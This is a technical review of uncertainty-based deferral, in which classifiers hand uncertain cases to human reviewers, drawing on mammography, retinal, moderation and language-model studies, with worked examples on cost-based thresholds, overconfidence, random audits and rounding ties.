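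Two radiologists had read every exam, and disagreements went to a further decision. The team wanted to know how many of these double readings an AI system could replace without missing more cancers or recalling more women for further tests.

Their system finds suspicious regions in the images and estimates the probability that each is malignant. It combines these estimates into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole exam, and separately calculates how uncertain it is. If the uncertainty is above a cutoff, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise the system decides alone, and recalls the woman if the score is high enough.

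*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* tested eight measures of uncertainty. Some used only the model's probability, while others used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off. The measures also differed in whether they covered every suspicious region or only the most suspicious one. Three of the eight saved work while keeping cancer detection and recalls at the level of double reading.

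The best measure was the entropy of the mean malignancy probability of the most suspicious region. It gives the same ranking as a variance score computed from that mean probability, but it doesn't measure how much the network's answers vary across repeated runs.

An earlier pilot by Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024), *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, compared these two quantities directly on 6,477 suspicious regions from 734 exams, half of them with cancer. At the same specificity (the share of harmless regions correctly cleared) as the radiologists, the network caught 92.1% of malignant regions overall. On the half of regions where it was most certain, it caught 96.9% when the researchers measured certainty by the variance across runs and 97.1% when they used the entropy of the average. The difference is far too small to show that either measure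 is better.

The larger study also showed that measuring uncertainty in only the most suspicious region was enough, which is faster than checking all of them. This surprised Verboom, who said in an interview for AJMC's *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025) that the team had expected measures covering all suspicious regions to work better.

The team set both cutoffs on half of the women and tested the system on the other half, so they didn't use the test data to choose the best automated share. In the test half, radiologists read 61.9% of exams and the system decided the other 38.1%.

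| Per 1,000 exams | Hybrid | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled | 23.6 or 23.7 | 23.9 |

RSNA, which published the study in its journal *Radiology*, gives both figures for the hybrid's recall rate, which differ by only about two women in the test half. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* gives 95% confidence intervals of 21.6 to 25.5 for recalls and 5.5 to 7.7 for cancers found. Neither rate differed significantly from that of double reading, but the study was too small to rule out a modest drop in cancers found.

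### Where the hybrid gained

The system was better at detecting cancer on the exams where it was certain, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 on the uncertain ones. At the radiologists' specificity, it caught 85.4% of cancers in the certain group, while the radiologists caught 88.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but this group contained fewer than 100 cancers in the test half, so a real gap of a few percentage points could easily go undetected.

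If the system had decided every exam, it would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice the radiologists' rate, to find about as many cancers as double reading.

*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* also describes a simpler hybrid that ignored uncertainty and sent the exams with the highest malignancy scores to radiologists. To keep cancer detection and recalls at the level of double reading, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of exams, compared with 61.9% under the uncertainty-based hybrid. Uncertainty may not account for all of that gap. The simpler hybrid could only clear exams on its own, so in a replay of recorded readings it could miss cancers that radiologists had found but could not find new ones. The uncertainty-based hybrid could also recall women on its own, which gave it a chance to make up for cancers it missed elsewhere.

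The hybrid would have missed only one cancer that screening had found, a case Allegretto describes in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. A 52-year-old woman had an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Only one of the two radiologists saw anything suspicious, and a further review led to her recall. The system gave the exam a score of 30 out of 100 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which was low enough to count as certain.

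This case also suggests that the system's probabilities were useful for ranking exams even though they were far too high. If an entropy of 0.57 counted as certain, every deferred exam had a higher entropy. Assuming that the team measured entropy in bits, each one had a mean predicted probability of malignancy of at least 0.13. Only 8.6 per 1,000 deferred exams involved cancer, so these probabilities overstated the risk more than tenfold. The team could still use them because it chose its cutoffs from observed results instead of assuming that the probabilities were accurate.

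### From recorded readings to live work

A replay of past decisions can't show how people behave when a machine takes over their easy cases. Radiologists in the hybrid system would see a different mix of exams, and might become more careful or more tired. In the Dutch data, exams with uncertain AI predictions more often came from younger women with dense breasts, and Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams.

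Harder exams may also take longer to read, but the team counted exams and did not measure reading time. If an uncertain exam takes one and a half times as long as a certain one, removing 38.1% of exams saves only about 29% of the time.

The results will also differ elsewhere, because all the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and the United States mostly uses a single radiologist per exam. Verboom told AJMC that the team's model was weaker than the best available because they needed one that let them experiment with uncertainty. A stronger model, though, might safely decide more exams.

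Patients may object to the recalls that the system makes alone, which were 19% of the total. Verboom pointed out that a recall is harder to explain to a woman when no person made the decision. The team's paper, quoted in AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, suggests letting the AI decide alone only when the malignancy score is low and the certainty is high. Radiologists would then read every exam that might lead to a recall. This would add only about 4.5 exams per 1,000 to their workload (19% of 23.7 recalls), raising their share from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

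When the study came out in August 2025, the team was planning a prospective study, which would test the approach on new exams as they arrive. RSNA reports that Verboom considers such a trial the ideal way to measure how much reading time the hybrid saves.

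## Does it pick the right cases near the decision boundary?

The variance score orders borderline cases correctly when the decision threshold is 0.5, the probabilities are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But its size near 0.5 is misleading, which matters when staff compare it with another number, such as a doctor's error rate. A threshold other than 0.5 causes a more serious problem, because the score still peaks at 0.5 rather than at the threshold.

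### The flat top

The score stays between 0.24 and 0.25 as m(x) goes from 0.4 to 0.6. Rounded to two decimals, it is 0.25 for every photograph with m(x) between about 0.43 and 0.57.

The score is also too small to stand in for an error rate. At m(x) = 0.5 it is only half the predicted error.

Suppose a doctor is wrong on 30% of difficult photographs. At m(x) = 0.5 the classifier is wrong on 50% of them, so sending them to the doctor would prevent 20 mistakes per 100 photographs. But if staff defer only when the variance score exceeds the doctor's error rate, they would never send this doctor anything, because even these photographs score only 0.25, which is the maximum.

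Doubling the score makes the comparison correct at m(x) = 0.5 but not at other values. At m(x) = 0.8, twice the score is 0.32, so staff would defer to the same doctor even though the classifier is wrong only 20% of the time. They should compare the doctor's error rate with the classifier's predicted error rate.

### Where the threshold should be

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) uses the common default, in which the answer is positive when the probability m is at least 0.5. Confidence is the larger of m and 1 - m, which ranks cases in the same order as the variance score. The system therefore requires the same confidence to accept a negative as to accept a positive. This suits the few clinics that consider a missed disease exactly as bad as an unnecessary appointment.

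Let a missed positive cost a and a false alarm cost b. If the classifier answers "negative", the expected cost is a·m. If it answers "positive", the expected cost is b(1 - m). The positive answer is cheaper when

a·m > b(1 - m), or m > b/(a + b).

So the best decision threshold is t = b/(a + b), which is 0.5 only when the costs are equal. This reasoning is old, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces cost-based evaluation in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the formula to computer security, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. Its system also sends analysts very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold.

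### The expected-cost score

A classifier that always gives the cheaper answer has an expected cost of

min(a·m, b(1 - m)).

This is also the amount a perfect reviewer would save on the case, not counting the review itself. It rises steadily until m reaches the decision threshold and then falls. When both costs are 1, it equals the predicted error.

Suppose a missed patient costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold is 0.1.

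| m(x) | Cheaper answer | Expected cost | Variance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Don't refer | 0.45 | 0.0475 |
| 0.1 | Either | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | Refer | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | Refer | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Doctors should start with the photograph at m(x) = 0.1, followed by those at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.05. The variance score puts the first three in reverse order. At 0.5, the classifier refers the patient and is wrong half the time, but each mistake is only a false alarm. At 0.1, referring causes a false alarm nine times in ten, while not referring misses a case one time in ten, and a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Either choice at 0.1 therefore has a higher expected harm than referring at 0.5.

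The expected cost peaks at ab/(a + b), which is always less than the smaller of the two costs. So if false alarms have the lower cost and the probabilities are true, a review is never worth more than the cost of one false alarm, because the clinic could refer the patient instead.

A threshold can also differ from 0.5 without anyone deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Raghu and colleagues, for example, set theirs to match the number of referrals doctors made. The 0.5 in their main results is the cutoff for a majority vote among doctors, not the threshold on m(x). If matching the doctors had produced a threshold of 0.2, and the probabilities were accurate, the clinic would be acting as if a missed patient were four times as bad as a false alarm, since (1 - 0.2)/0.2 = 4. Their more elaborate alternative also had a mismatch, because the network that predicted the classifier's errors learned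 from answers at a threshold of 0.5.

This mismatch seems to have mattered little for finding the safest photographs. Raghu and colleagues also tried counting a photograph as referable when more than 30% or 40% of doctors said so. This changed how many patients the classifier had to refer, but the error-free groups stayed the same size. The safest photographs by variance score have m(x) close to 0 or 1, so they are on the same side of any moderate threshold. The order of the doubtful photographs is more sensitive to the choice of threshold.

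### Why rare conditions make the mismatch common

If 2% of patients have a disease, a good classifier will give most patients a probability near 0.02 and very few a probability above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, it may miss most of the people who are ill. Missing a rare disease also tends to be harmful, so clinics have good reason to choose a much lower threshold.

When every m(x) is below 0.5, the variance score ranks cases by m(x). Doctors start with the patients most likely to be ill, whom the classifier already refers, and reach the patients near the threshold later. That order may suit a clinic that wants to treat the sickest patients first, but it is a poor way to find serious mistakes.

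Here is an example with 1,000 patients, 59 of whom are ill on average. The costs are 9 and 1 as before.

| m(x) | Patients | Variance score | Expected cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 0.1275 | 0.85 |
| 0.08 | 150 | 0.0736 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 700 | 0.0099 | 0.09 |

The order of the queue matters less when the doctor can review more cases. With 50 reviews by a perfect doctor, the variance queue saves 25 and the expected-cost queue saves 42.5. With 200 reviews, they save 146 and 157. With 300, both queues cover the same patients and save 218.

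Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, in *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration*. Their system predicts whether an advertising request will lead to a click, a visit, an item in the cart and a purchase. It blocks requests that look worthless but lets the most uncertain ones through for further evaluation. They point out that m(1 - m) is highest at m = 0.5, while predictions for a rare event cluster around its low base rate. A request with a predicted purchase probability near 0.5 therefore counts as highly uncertain, even though such a high value is already strong evidence of a sale.

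One study measured uncertainty as the variance of predictions across several sampled sets of network weights, which differs from the plain variance score. For clicks and visits, which were relatively balanced, uncertainty peaked near a predicted probability of 0.5. For the two rare events, items in the cart and purchases, uncertainty rose with the predicted probability (correlations of 0.887 and 0.932), so it added little information beyond the probability itself.

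When the team let requests through based on uncertainty about purchases, they gained hardly any extra purchases. Using uncertainty about clicks worked better, but this approach requires a related event that is more common, and a clinic may not have one.

### Evidence from imbalanced data

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) ran tests on 15 datasets in which 0.17% to 30% of cases were positive, with positives including card fraud, failing truck parts and malignant breast lesions. They set the cost of a missed positive at 10 and of a false alarm at 1, which makes the best threshold 1/11, or about 0.09. Without human review, the cost per case was 0.682 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.510 with the cost-based threshold, a quarter less.

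They also tested conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible labels. It uses labelled data to choose a cutoff so that the set contains the true label for a chosen share of cases, here 90%. The system defers a case if the set contains both labels or neither.

Ordinary conformal prediction uses one cutoff, q. It includes "positive" in the prediction set if 1 - m(x) is at most q, and "negative" if m(x) is at most q. The system therefore defers cases with m(x) between q and 1 - q. This band is centred on 0.5, and a cutoff on the variance score could also produce it. Mondrian conformal prediction, a variant, sets a separate cutoff for each label, so the band can lie anywhere.

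| Method | Share deferred | Positives whose set included "positive" | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold, no deferral | 0% | 80.0% | 0.340 |
| One cutoff | 12.5% | 30.5% | 0.413 |
| A cutoff for each label | 38.3% | 92.2% | 0.143 |

These costs appear to exclude the cost of human review, since another method in the same comparison deferred 71.9% of cases at a cost of only 0.021. So even with an eighth of the cases reviewed at no added cost, the band centred on 0.5 did worse than the cost-based threshold did without any reviewers.

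However, the comparison combines two faults of the one-cutoff method. It defers the wrong cases, and it answers "negative" to everything below its band. A case at m(x) = 0.2 could get that answer at an expected cost of 2, when the expected cost of "positive" would be 0.8. A clinic that combines a variance queue with the right decision threshold avoids the second fault. The method with separate cutoffs also deferred three times as many cases, so the table doesn't show how much it gained from placing the band better. The paper also reports the average cost of the cost-based threshold as 0.510 in one place and 0.340 in another, so the size of any gain is uncertain.

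Another result suggests that some of the probabilities were very inaccurate. When a missed positive cost 50, Singh and colleagues found that a review was worth up to 4.35. With accurate probabilities and a false alarm cost of 1, it would be worth at most 50/51, or about 0.98. Reviewers were probably also correcting errors caused by the inaccurate probabilities.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, examined which patients a system misses when it defers its most uncertain cases. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs and sorted them into four grades of diabetic retinopathy, the upper two of which need treatment. The system deferred the most uncertain 20% of test photographs. Among the remaining patients who needed treatment, they counted how many the classifier had graded as safe.

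| Deferral score | Serious cases graded as safe |
|---|---|
| 1 minus top probability | 43.9% |
| Entropy | 40.1% |
| Disagreement between runs, all grades | 33.9% |
| Disagreement about the serious grades, divided by their mean probability | 30.2% |

The last two scores compare 30 randomized runs of the network, so they use information that a single m(x) doesn't contain. More than half of the improvement over entropy came from measuring disagreement among the runs, and the rest from concentrating on the serious grades.

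Dividing by the mean matters because a probability with mean μ can't have a variance above μ(1 - μ). The most serious grade had a mean probability of about 0.06, so its variance could be at most 0.056, however much the runs disagreed. Without the division, a score based on the variance of the serious grades missed 40.9%, about as many as entropy did. The best score's advantage also depended on how the researchers randomized the network. With another common method, that score was barely better than disagreement over all grades, averaged across review budgets.

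Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that deferral can lower measured performance on the automated cases. Their models predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from medical records, chest X-rays or both. They deferred patients by entropy, which ranks patients in the same order as variance for each yes-or-no condition. For their main model, the average AUC for detecting a condition was 0.739 on all patients but, averaged over many cutoffs, 0.705 on the patients who were not deferred.

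Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the drop in AUC to poor calibration on the rarer label, but rarity alone could produce such a drop. If all the predicted probabilities for a condition are below 0.5, deferring by entropy sends the most likely positives to doctors first. The classifier keeps patients with similarly low probabilities, who are hard to tell apart, so its AUC can fall even as doctors receive the patients who need their attention. The drop is a reason for caution about the cases the classifier keeps, but it doesn't show that doctors and the classifier together did worse.

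Giving rare positives more weight in training raised the AUC on kept patients from 0.705 to 0.764, although the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. The AUC may have risen because the extra weight pushes the probabilities up, which brings borderline patients closer to 0.5, where entropy peaks.

Deferring cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5 can still be useful when a classifier misses many positives. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), most methods recognized only about half of the glaucoma images. But deferring the cases with the most uncertain output probabilities raised balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on diseased eyes and the accuracy on healthy eyes.

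### Moving the peak to the threshold

If a clinic knows the costs of both mistakes, it can rank cases by expected cost. If it knows only its threshold t, it can rank them by the smaller of m(1 - t) and t(1 - m), which gives the same order if the threshold reflects the costs. Either way, the probabilities must be accurate, especially the small ones. If a missed positive has a cost of 9 and a false alarm has a cost of 1, a photograph at m(x) = 0.05 has an expected cost of 0.45, but if its true probability is 0.025, the expected cost is 0.225.

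Distance from the threshold is a simpler alternative, but staff should measure it in log-odds, ln(m/(1 - m)). On the probability scale, a case with m = 0.001 is slightly closer to a threshold of 0.1 than a case with m = 0.2, even though their expected costs are 0.009 and 0.8. In log-odds, the first case is 4.7 from the threshold and the second is only 0.8 away.

This remedy amounts to using the variance score on adjusted probabilities. For a threshold of 0.1, the adjustment multiplies the odds m/(1 - m) by 9 and converts them back to a probability. The values 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 become about 0.32, 0.5, 0.79 and 0.9, so the variance score peaks where the original m(x) was 0.1.

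The new order is 0.1, 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, which still differs from the order by expected cost. Log-odds distance treats the two sides of the threshold alike, whereas expected cost halves between 0.1 and 0.05 but falls by only 22% between 0.1 and 0.3. For a clinic that sets its threshold by a referral quota, log-odds distance does have one advantage, which is that it stays the same if the network overstates all the odds by the same factor, because the threshold moves with them.

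If each review costs c and the reviewer is always right, the clinic should defer a case when m(x) is between c/a and 1 - c/b. In the river example, where a missed warm day costs a = 100, a false alarm b = 3 and a review c = 1, the band runs from 0.01 to 0.667. No cutoff on the variance score can produce that band, because a cutoff low enough to include 0.01 also includes everything up to 0.99.

For a fixed number of reviews, Yu and colleagues rank days by expected saving, which is the expected cost of the automatic answer minus the expected cost of deferring. They defer the days with the largest savings first and stop when the saving reaches zero. They prove that this is optimal if the estimates are correct, and that each extra review saves no more than the one before it.

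Changing the decision threshold may reduce costs more than changing the review queue. On the river data, the automatic answers cost about 2.6 per day with a threshold of 0.5. A cost-sensitive threshold lowered that to 0.596 without any reviews, which is most of the way to the 0.416 that the confidence rule reached with an expert's help.

A clinic that can't quantify the harm of its mistakes can estimate the limits from labelled cases. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) do this in *AUC-based Selective Classification* for tasks such as credit scoring, to raise the AUC on the cases the classifier keeps. If the AUC is 0.8 and 10% of cases are positive, their lower limit is roughly the m(x) that 80% of positives exceed. Their upper limit is the m(x) that 72% of all cases fall below, because 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The band depends on where the scores of positives and negatives overlap, so it can lie well below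 0.5.

Estimating limits requires enough examples of the rare class. Singh and colleagues recommend more stable methods when there are fewer than 50 positives for setting a cutoff. In their card-fraud data, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, so finding 50 positives would take about 29,000 labelled transactions.

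## What happens when the model is very confident?

When m(x) is close to 0 or 1, the variance score almost equals the predicted error, so it is only as accurate as the model's most extreme probabilities.

Suppose a network gives a photograph m = 0.99, but only 60% of patients with such photographs need a referral. If q is the true probability, the expected squared error of the forecast is

q(1 - q) + (q - m)² = 0.24 + 0.1521 ≈ 0.39.

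The variance score of 0.0099 is about 40 times too small. The clinic expects one wrong referral per 100 such photographs and gets 40.

The model can understate its chance of error by a much larger factor when it is very confident. If its predicted probability m(x) is 0.99, the predicted chance of a mistake is 0.01, and the true chance can be up to 100 times higher. At 0.9999, it can be up to 10,000 times higher. At 0.5, it can be at most twice as high, because no probability exceeds 1.

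### How confident errors arise

One cause is ordinary training, which usually minimizes log loss. According to *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024), the push this loss exerts on each raw output equals the label minus the predicted probability. For a photograph labelled "refer", the push is 0.1 at m = 0.9 and 0.01 at m = 0.99, but it never reaches zero. So even when a network classifies every training photograph correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the predicted probabilities more extreme. Doubling all the log-odds turns 0.99 into 0.9999 and cuts the loss on a correctly classified photograph from 0.01 to 0.0001, but it doesn't make the network right more often on new patients.

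If training inflates all the log-odds by the same factor, the order of the cases stays the same, and temperature scaling can correct the inflation by dividing the log-odds by a constant.

Misleading surface cues do more harm because they change the order in which cases are deferred. Suppose a hospital that treats advanced disease has a camera that leaves a dark rim on its photographs. A network trained on those photographs may learn to treat the rim as a sign of disease. If an ordinary clinic then buys the same camera, the network may give m(x) = 0.99 to a healthy eye.

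Such errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of photographs at most clinics and on 30% at the clinic with the new camera. If m(x) is near 1 for every mistake at that clinic and near 0.5 for every mistake elsewhere, deferral could remove all the mistakes at the other clinics and none at the one with the new camera. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines how deferring the least confident cases can widen the differences between groups.

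Inputs unlike the training data are a third cause. In many networks, m(x) moves away from 0.5 rather than towards it as inputs become less like the training data.

### Why networks can be certain about strange inputs

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

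The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α, which traces a straight path away from the origin. It has three steps:

1. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one for good.
2. Inside that last region, the log-odds are a straight line in α, such as 0.5α + 0.2.
3. Unless the slope is zero, the log-odds grow without limit in one direction, and m(x) approaches 0 or 1.

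If the path has already entered its last region by α = 1, this line gives m = 0.67 at α = 1, 0.995 at α = 10 and 0.99996 at α = 20. The variance score drops from 0.22 to 0.00004 as the input moves further from the training data, and the proof does not guarantee that the confident answer is correct.

The theorem applies only to networks made of ReLUs or other piecewise linear parts. No two classes may have identical weights in a region, since the slope between them would then be zero, but Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network. The result covers almost all directions, excluding those in which two classes tie. Most importantly, the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. It is more relevant to inputs such as uncapped transaction amounts.

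Hein and colleagues also tested how far images of random noise had to be scaled up before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. So limiting pixels to valid values does little to prevent high confidence on scaled-up noise.

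The effect is weaker for real but unfamiliar images. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. With ten classes, complete uncertainty would be 10%. Training the network to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to provoke confident answers, lowered its average confidence on the house numbers to 26%. On CIFAR-100, whose images look more like those the network was trained to classify, average confidence was still 76%.

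### Measurements on changed data

Very confident errors can be rare on familiar data. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health classifier with 120 classes. On the paper's own test images, a compressed version made 82 mistakes with confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. According to the paper, the calibration figures don't describe confidence on images from other sources.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks, most of them pretrained, on four satellite and aerial classification tasks with 10 to 45 classes, adding simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. To score how well the images were ranked for deferral, it averaged the error rate on accepted images over every possible share of deferred images, then subtracted the average that a perfect ranking would give, so a lower score is better. The last column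 shows roughly the score a random order would give at the same accuracy.

| Clouds | Accuracy | Excess error, ranked by confidence | Excess error, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 |

Without clouds, ranking cases by confidence removed about three quarters of the excess error of a random order. It removed about half at cloud level 3 and less than a third at level 5, which was still better than chance.

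Lehmann and colleagues also report that deferring the least confident 10% of images stopped raising accuracy as the damage grew, and slightly lowered it for a few networks. This is partly because deferring so few images can't raise accuracy much when most answers are wrong. If 85% of the answers are wrong, deferring only mistakes would raise accuracy on the remaining images from 15% to just 16.7%.

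The confident errors are the stronger evidence. Averaged over the networks and types of damage, at least 9.9% of the altered images got a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. A clinic that automated every case above that level would act on all of those wrong answers. But the damage was artificial, and at level 5 cloud covered the whole scene, so these figures come from a severe test and can't predict the error rate after a change of camera.

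*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) includes a yes-or-no task, finding tumours in images of tissue. With a conventional image network, the error rate on accepted images, averaged over all cutoffs, was 1.0% on familiar data and 14.3% on tissue from a different source. Rabanser and Papernot also found that ranking by confidence fell further short of the ideal order on tissue from a new hospital system. The moderation study's drop on news comments is harder to interpret because mistakes were rarer there.

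Confidence can also stay high when evidence is missing. When *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini a third as many video frames, the model's confidence changed only modestly.

Despite these failures, a clinic doesn't necessarily have a better score to use. Jaeger and colleagues compared plain confidence with more elaborate scores, and none beat it consistently across the different kinds of change. Scores designed to spot unfamiliar inputs did best on images from unrelated classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. They generally did worse than plain confidence on blurred images or tissue from another hospital.

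### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a case by choosing between two answers. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) prompts the model to answer A or B and takes the difference between the raw outputs for the two letters as the log-odds of "true". It randomizes which letter means "true" because the models tended strongly to output one letter whatever it stood for.

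The model's probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, Tsymbalov (2025) had language models check whether another classifier had correctly labelled customers' messages. Their probabilities peaked at both ends, and became more extreme when the models wrote out their reasoning first. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same two peaks in moderation classifiers at Meta.

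Liu and colleagues explain why reasoning has this effect. The written reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model gives its answer, so the probability of the final word measures how well the answer fits that reasoning. It leaves out the chance that the model would have reasoned to the opposite answer. Including that chance requires averaging over several attempts.

Suppose a moderator runs the model ten times on a comment. Seven runs classify it as breaking the rules, each with m(x) = 0.999, and three classify it as not breaking them, each with m(x) = 0.001. Each run has a variance score of 0.001, but the average probability is 0.70, which has a score of 0.21.

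In Meta's tests, averaging moved some of the extreme probabilities towards the middle but improved results only slightly. At a cutoff where 90% of flagged items were real violations, the share of violations caught rose by between 0.03 and 0.05, and a single randomly sampled answer was enough for a gain of 0.03. On another task, asking the model to reconsider its first decision before giving a final one raised that share from 0.05 to 0.59.

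Factors other than reasoning can also make a model very confident. *The Silent Vote* (2026) notes that training models to follow human preferences concentrates their output probabilities on fewer options, and argues that restricting the output to the allowed labels adds to the overconfidence. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.0002 and other words the rest, rescaling the two labels to add up to 1 raises "yes" from 0.02 to 0.99.

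*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) objects more fundamentally to reading these numbers as probabilities of events. A model trained to give the best response has a different goal from one trained to estimate how often something happens. If 60% of patients with certain symptoms are ill, the best single answer to "Is this patient ill?" is "yes" every time. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "yes" therefore responds well, but its m(x) gives almost no information about the 60% rate.

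Still, the probabilities are somewhat useful for identifying errors. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested eleven models with downloadable weights on five text tasks, without having them write out their reasoning. Probabilities calculated from the models' raw outputs separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Asking a model to state its confidence, or sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed, gave an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.66.

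The exact probabilities are less trustworthy. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gave models about 20 worked examples and then a new case to classify. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.3 for Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. Either gap is far too large for a team that wants to automate cases with a predicted error of 0.1%.

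### Random audits

If a classifier underestimates its error on the cases it is most confident about, a team that reviews the highest-variance cases first may never discover the problem. Suppose a moderation team has 10,000 cases and can review 1,000. The classifier predicts an error rate of about 0.1% on 6,000 of the 10,000, so the team expects 6 errors among them, but there are really 60. The other 4,000 cases all have higher variance scores, so all 1,000 reviews go to those and the team finds none of the 60 errors. It would have to review more than 40% of all cases to reach any of them.

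To measure the problem, the team can set aside 120 reviews for cases drawn at random from the 6,000. If the true error rate is 1%, the team will find 1.2 errors on average and leave about 59 uncorrected. There is also a 30% chance that it will find none.

If one in five of the last 120 cases in the ordinary queue was a mistake, the team gives up 24 corrections to make about one in the audit. In return, it gets a rough estimate of the error rate. One error in 120 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.02% to 4.6% (a 95% confidence interval), which includes the model's own estimate of 0.1%. After ten such audits, 12 errors in 1,200 cases would put the rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and the team could reject the model's estimate.

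*ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an established method that uses the same kind of interval to choose a confidence cutoff with a guaranteed limit on the error rate of accepted cases. The guarantee holds only for new cases that resemble the labelled ones, so a team whose data keeps changing has to keep auditing.

The team should get a second opinion whenever an auditor disagrees with the classifier, because an auditor who is wrong on 1% of easy cases would report about as many false errors as real ones. If the confirmed errors have something in common, such as a new slang word or a particular camera, the team can send every case of that kind to people regardless of m(x).

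### Ties caused by rounding

Rounding in software can also erase the order of confident cases. If z is the log-odds, then m(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)). In 32-bit arithmetic, a common default for neural networks, 1 + e^(-17) (about 1.00000004) rounds to exactly 1. So every case with log-odds above about 17 has an m(x) of exactly 1 and a variance score of exactly zero. The threshold is about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

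Rounding affects probabilities near 1 more than those near 0, because computers can store numbers near 0 much more finely. A case with log-odds of -30 keeps a tiny positive score, while a case with log-odds of 18 gets zero. The queue then puts the first case ahead of the second, even though the second case's score should be about 160,000 times larger.

Jaeger and colleagues found the problem when they stored their networks' outputs in 16 bits to save disk space. They were surprised that the usual 32 bits could also cause harm. The table shows two of their tasks, both with a vision transformer, a type of image network that tends to be very confident.

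| Task | Precision | Cases rounded to 1 | AUC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16-bit | 92.2% | 0.693 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 81.8% | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64-bit | 1.9% | 0.949 |
| Tumour tissue | 16-bit | 82.0% | 0.886 |
| Tumour tissue | 32-bit | 14.5% | 0.964 |
| Tumour tissue | 64-bit | 0.0% | 0.964 |

The harm depends on how many cases tie and on the review budget. Tied cases are at the back of the queue, so a team that reviews 10% of cases usually doesn't reach them. But when 92.2% of cases tie, the team runs out of ranked cases after 7.8% and chooses the rest of its 10% at random or in file order.

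Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit arithmetic or temperature scaling before the conversion to probabilities. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is simpler to rank cases by the absolute value of the log-odds, smallest first. This gives the same order as the exact variance score, and 32-bit arithmetic can distinguish log-odds of 18 from log-odds of 30. Staff must take the log-odds directly from the network's raw outputs, because a probability already rounded to 1 converts back to infinite log-odds. If the decision threshold isn't 0.5, they can subtract the threshold's log-odds before taking the absolute value.

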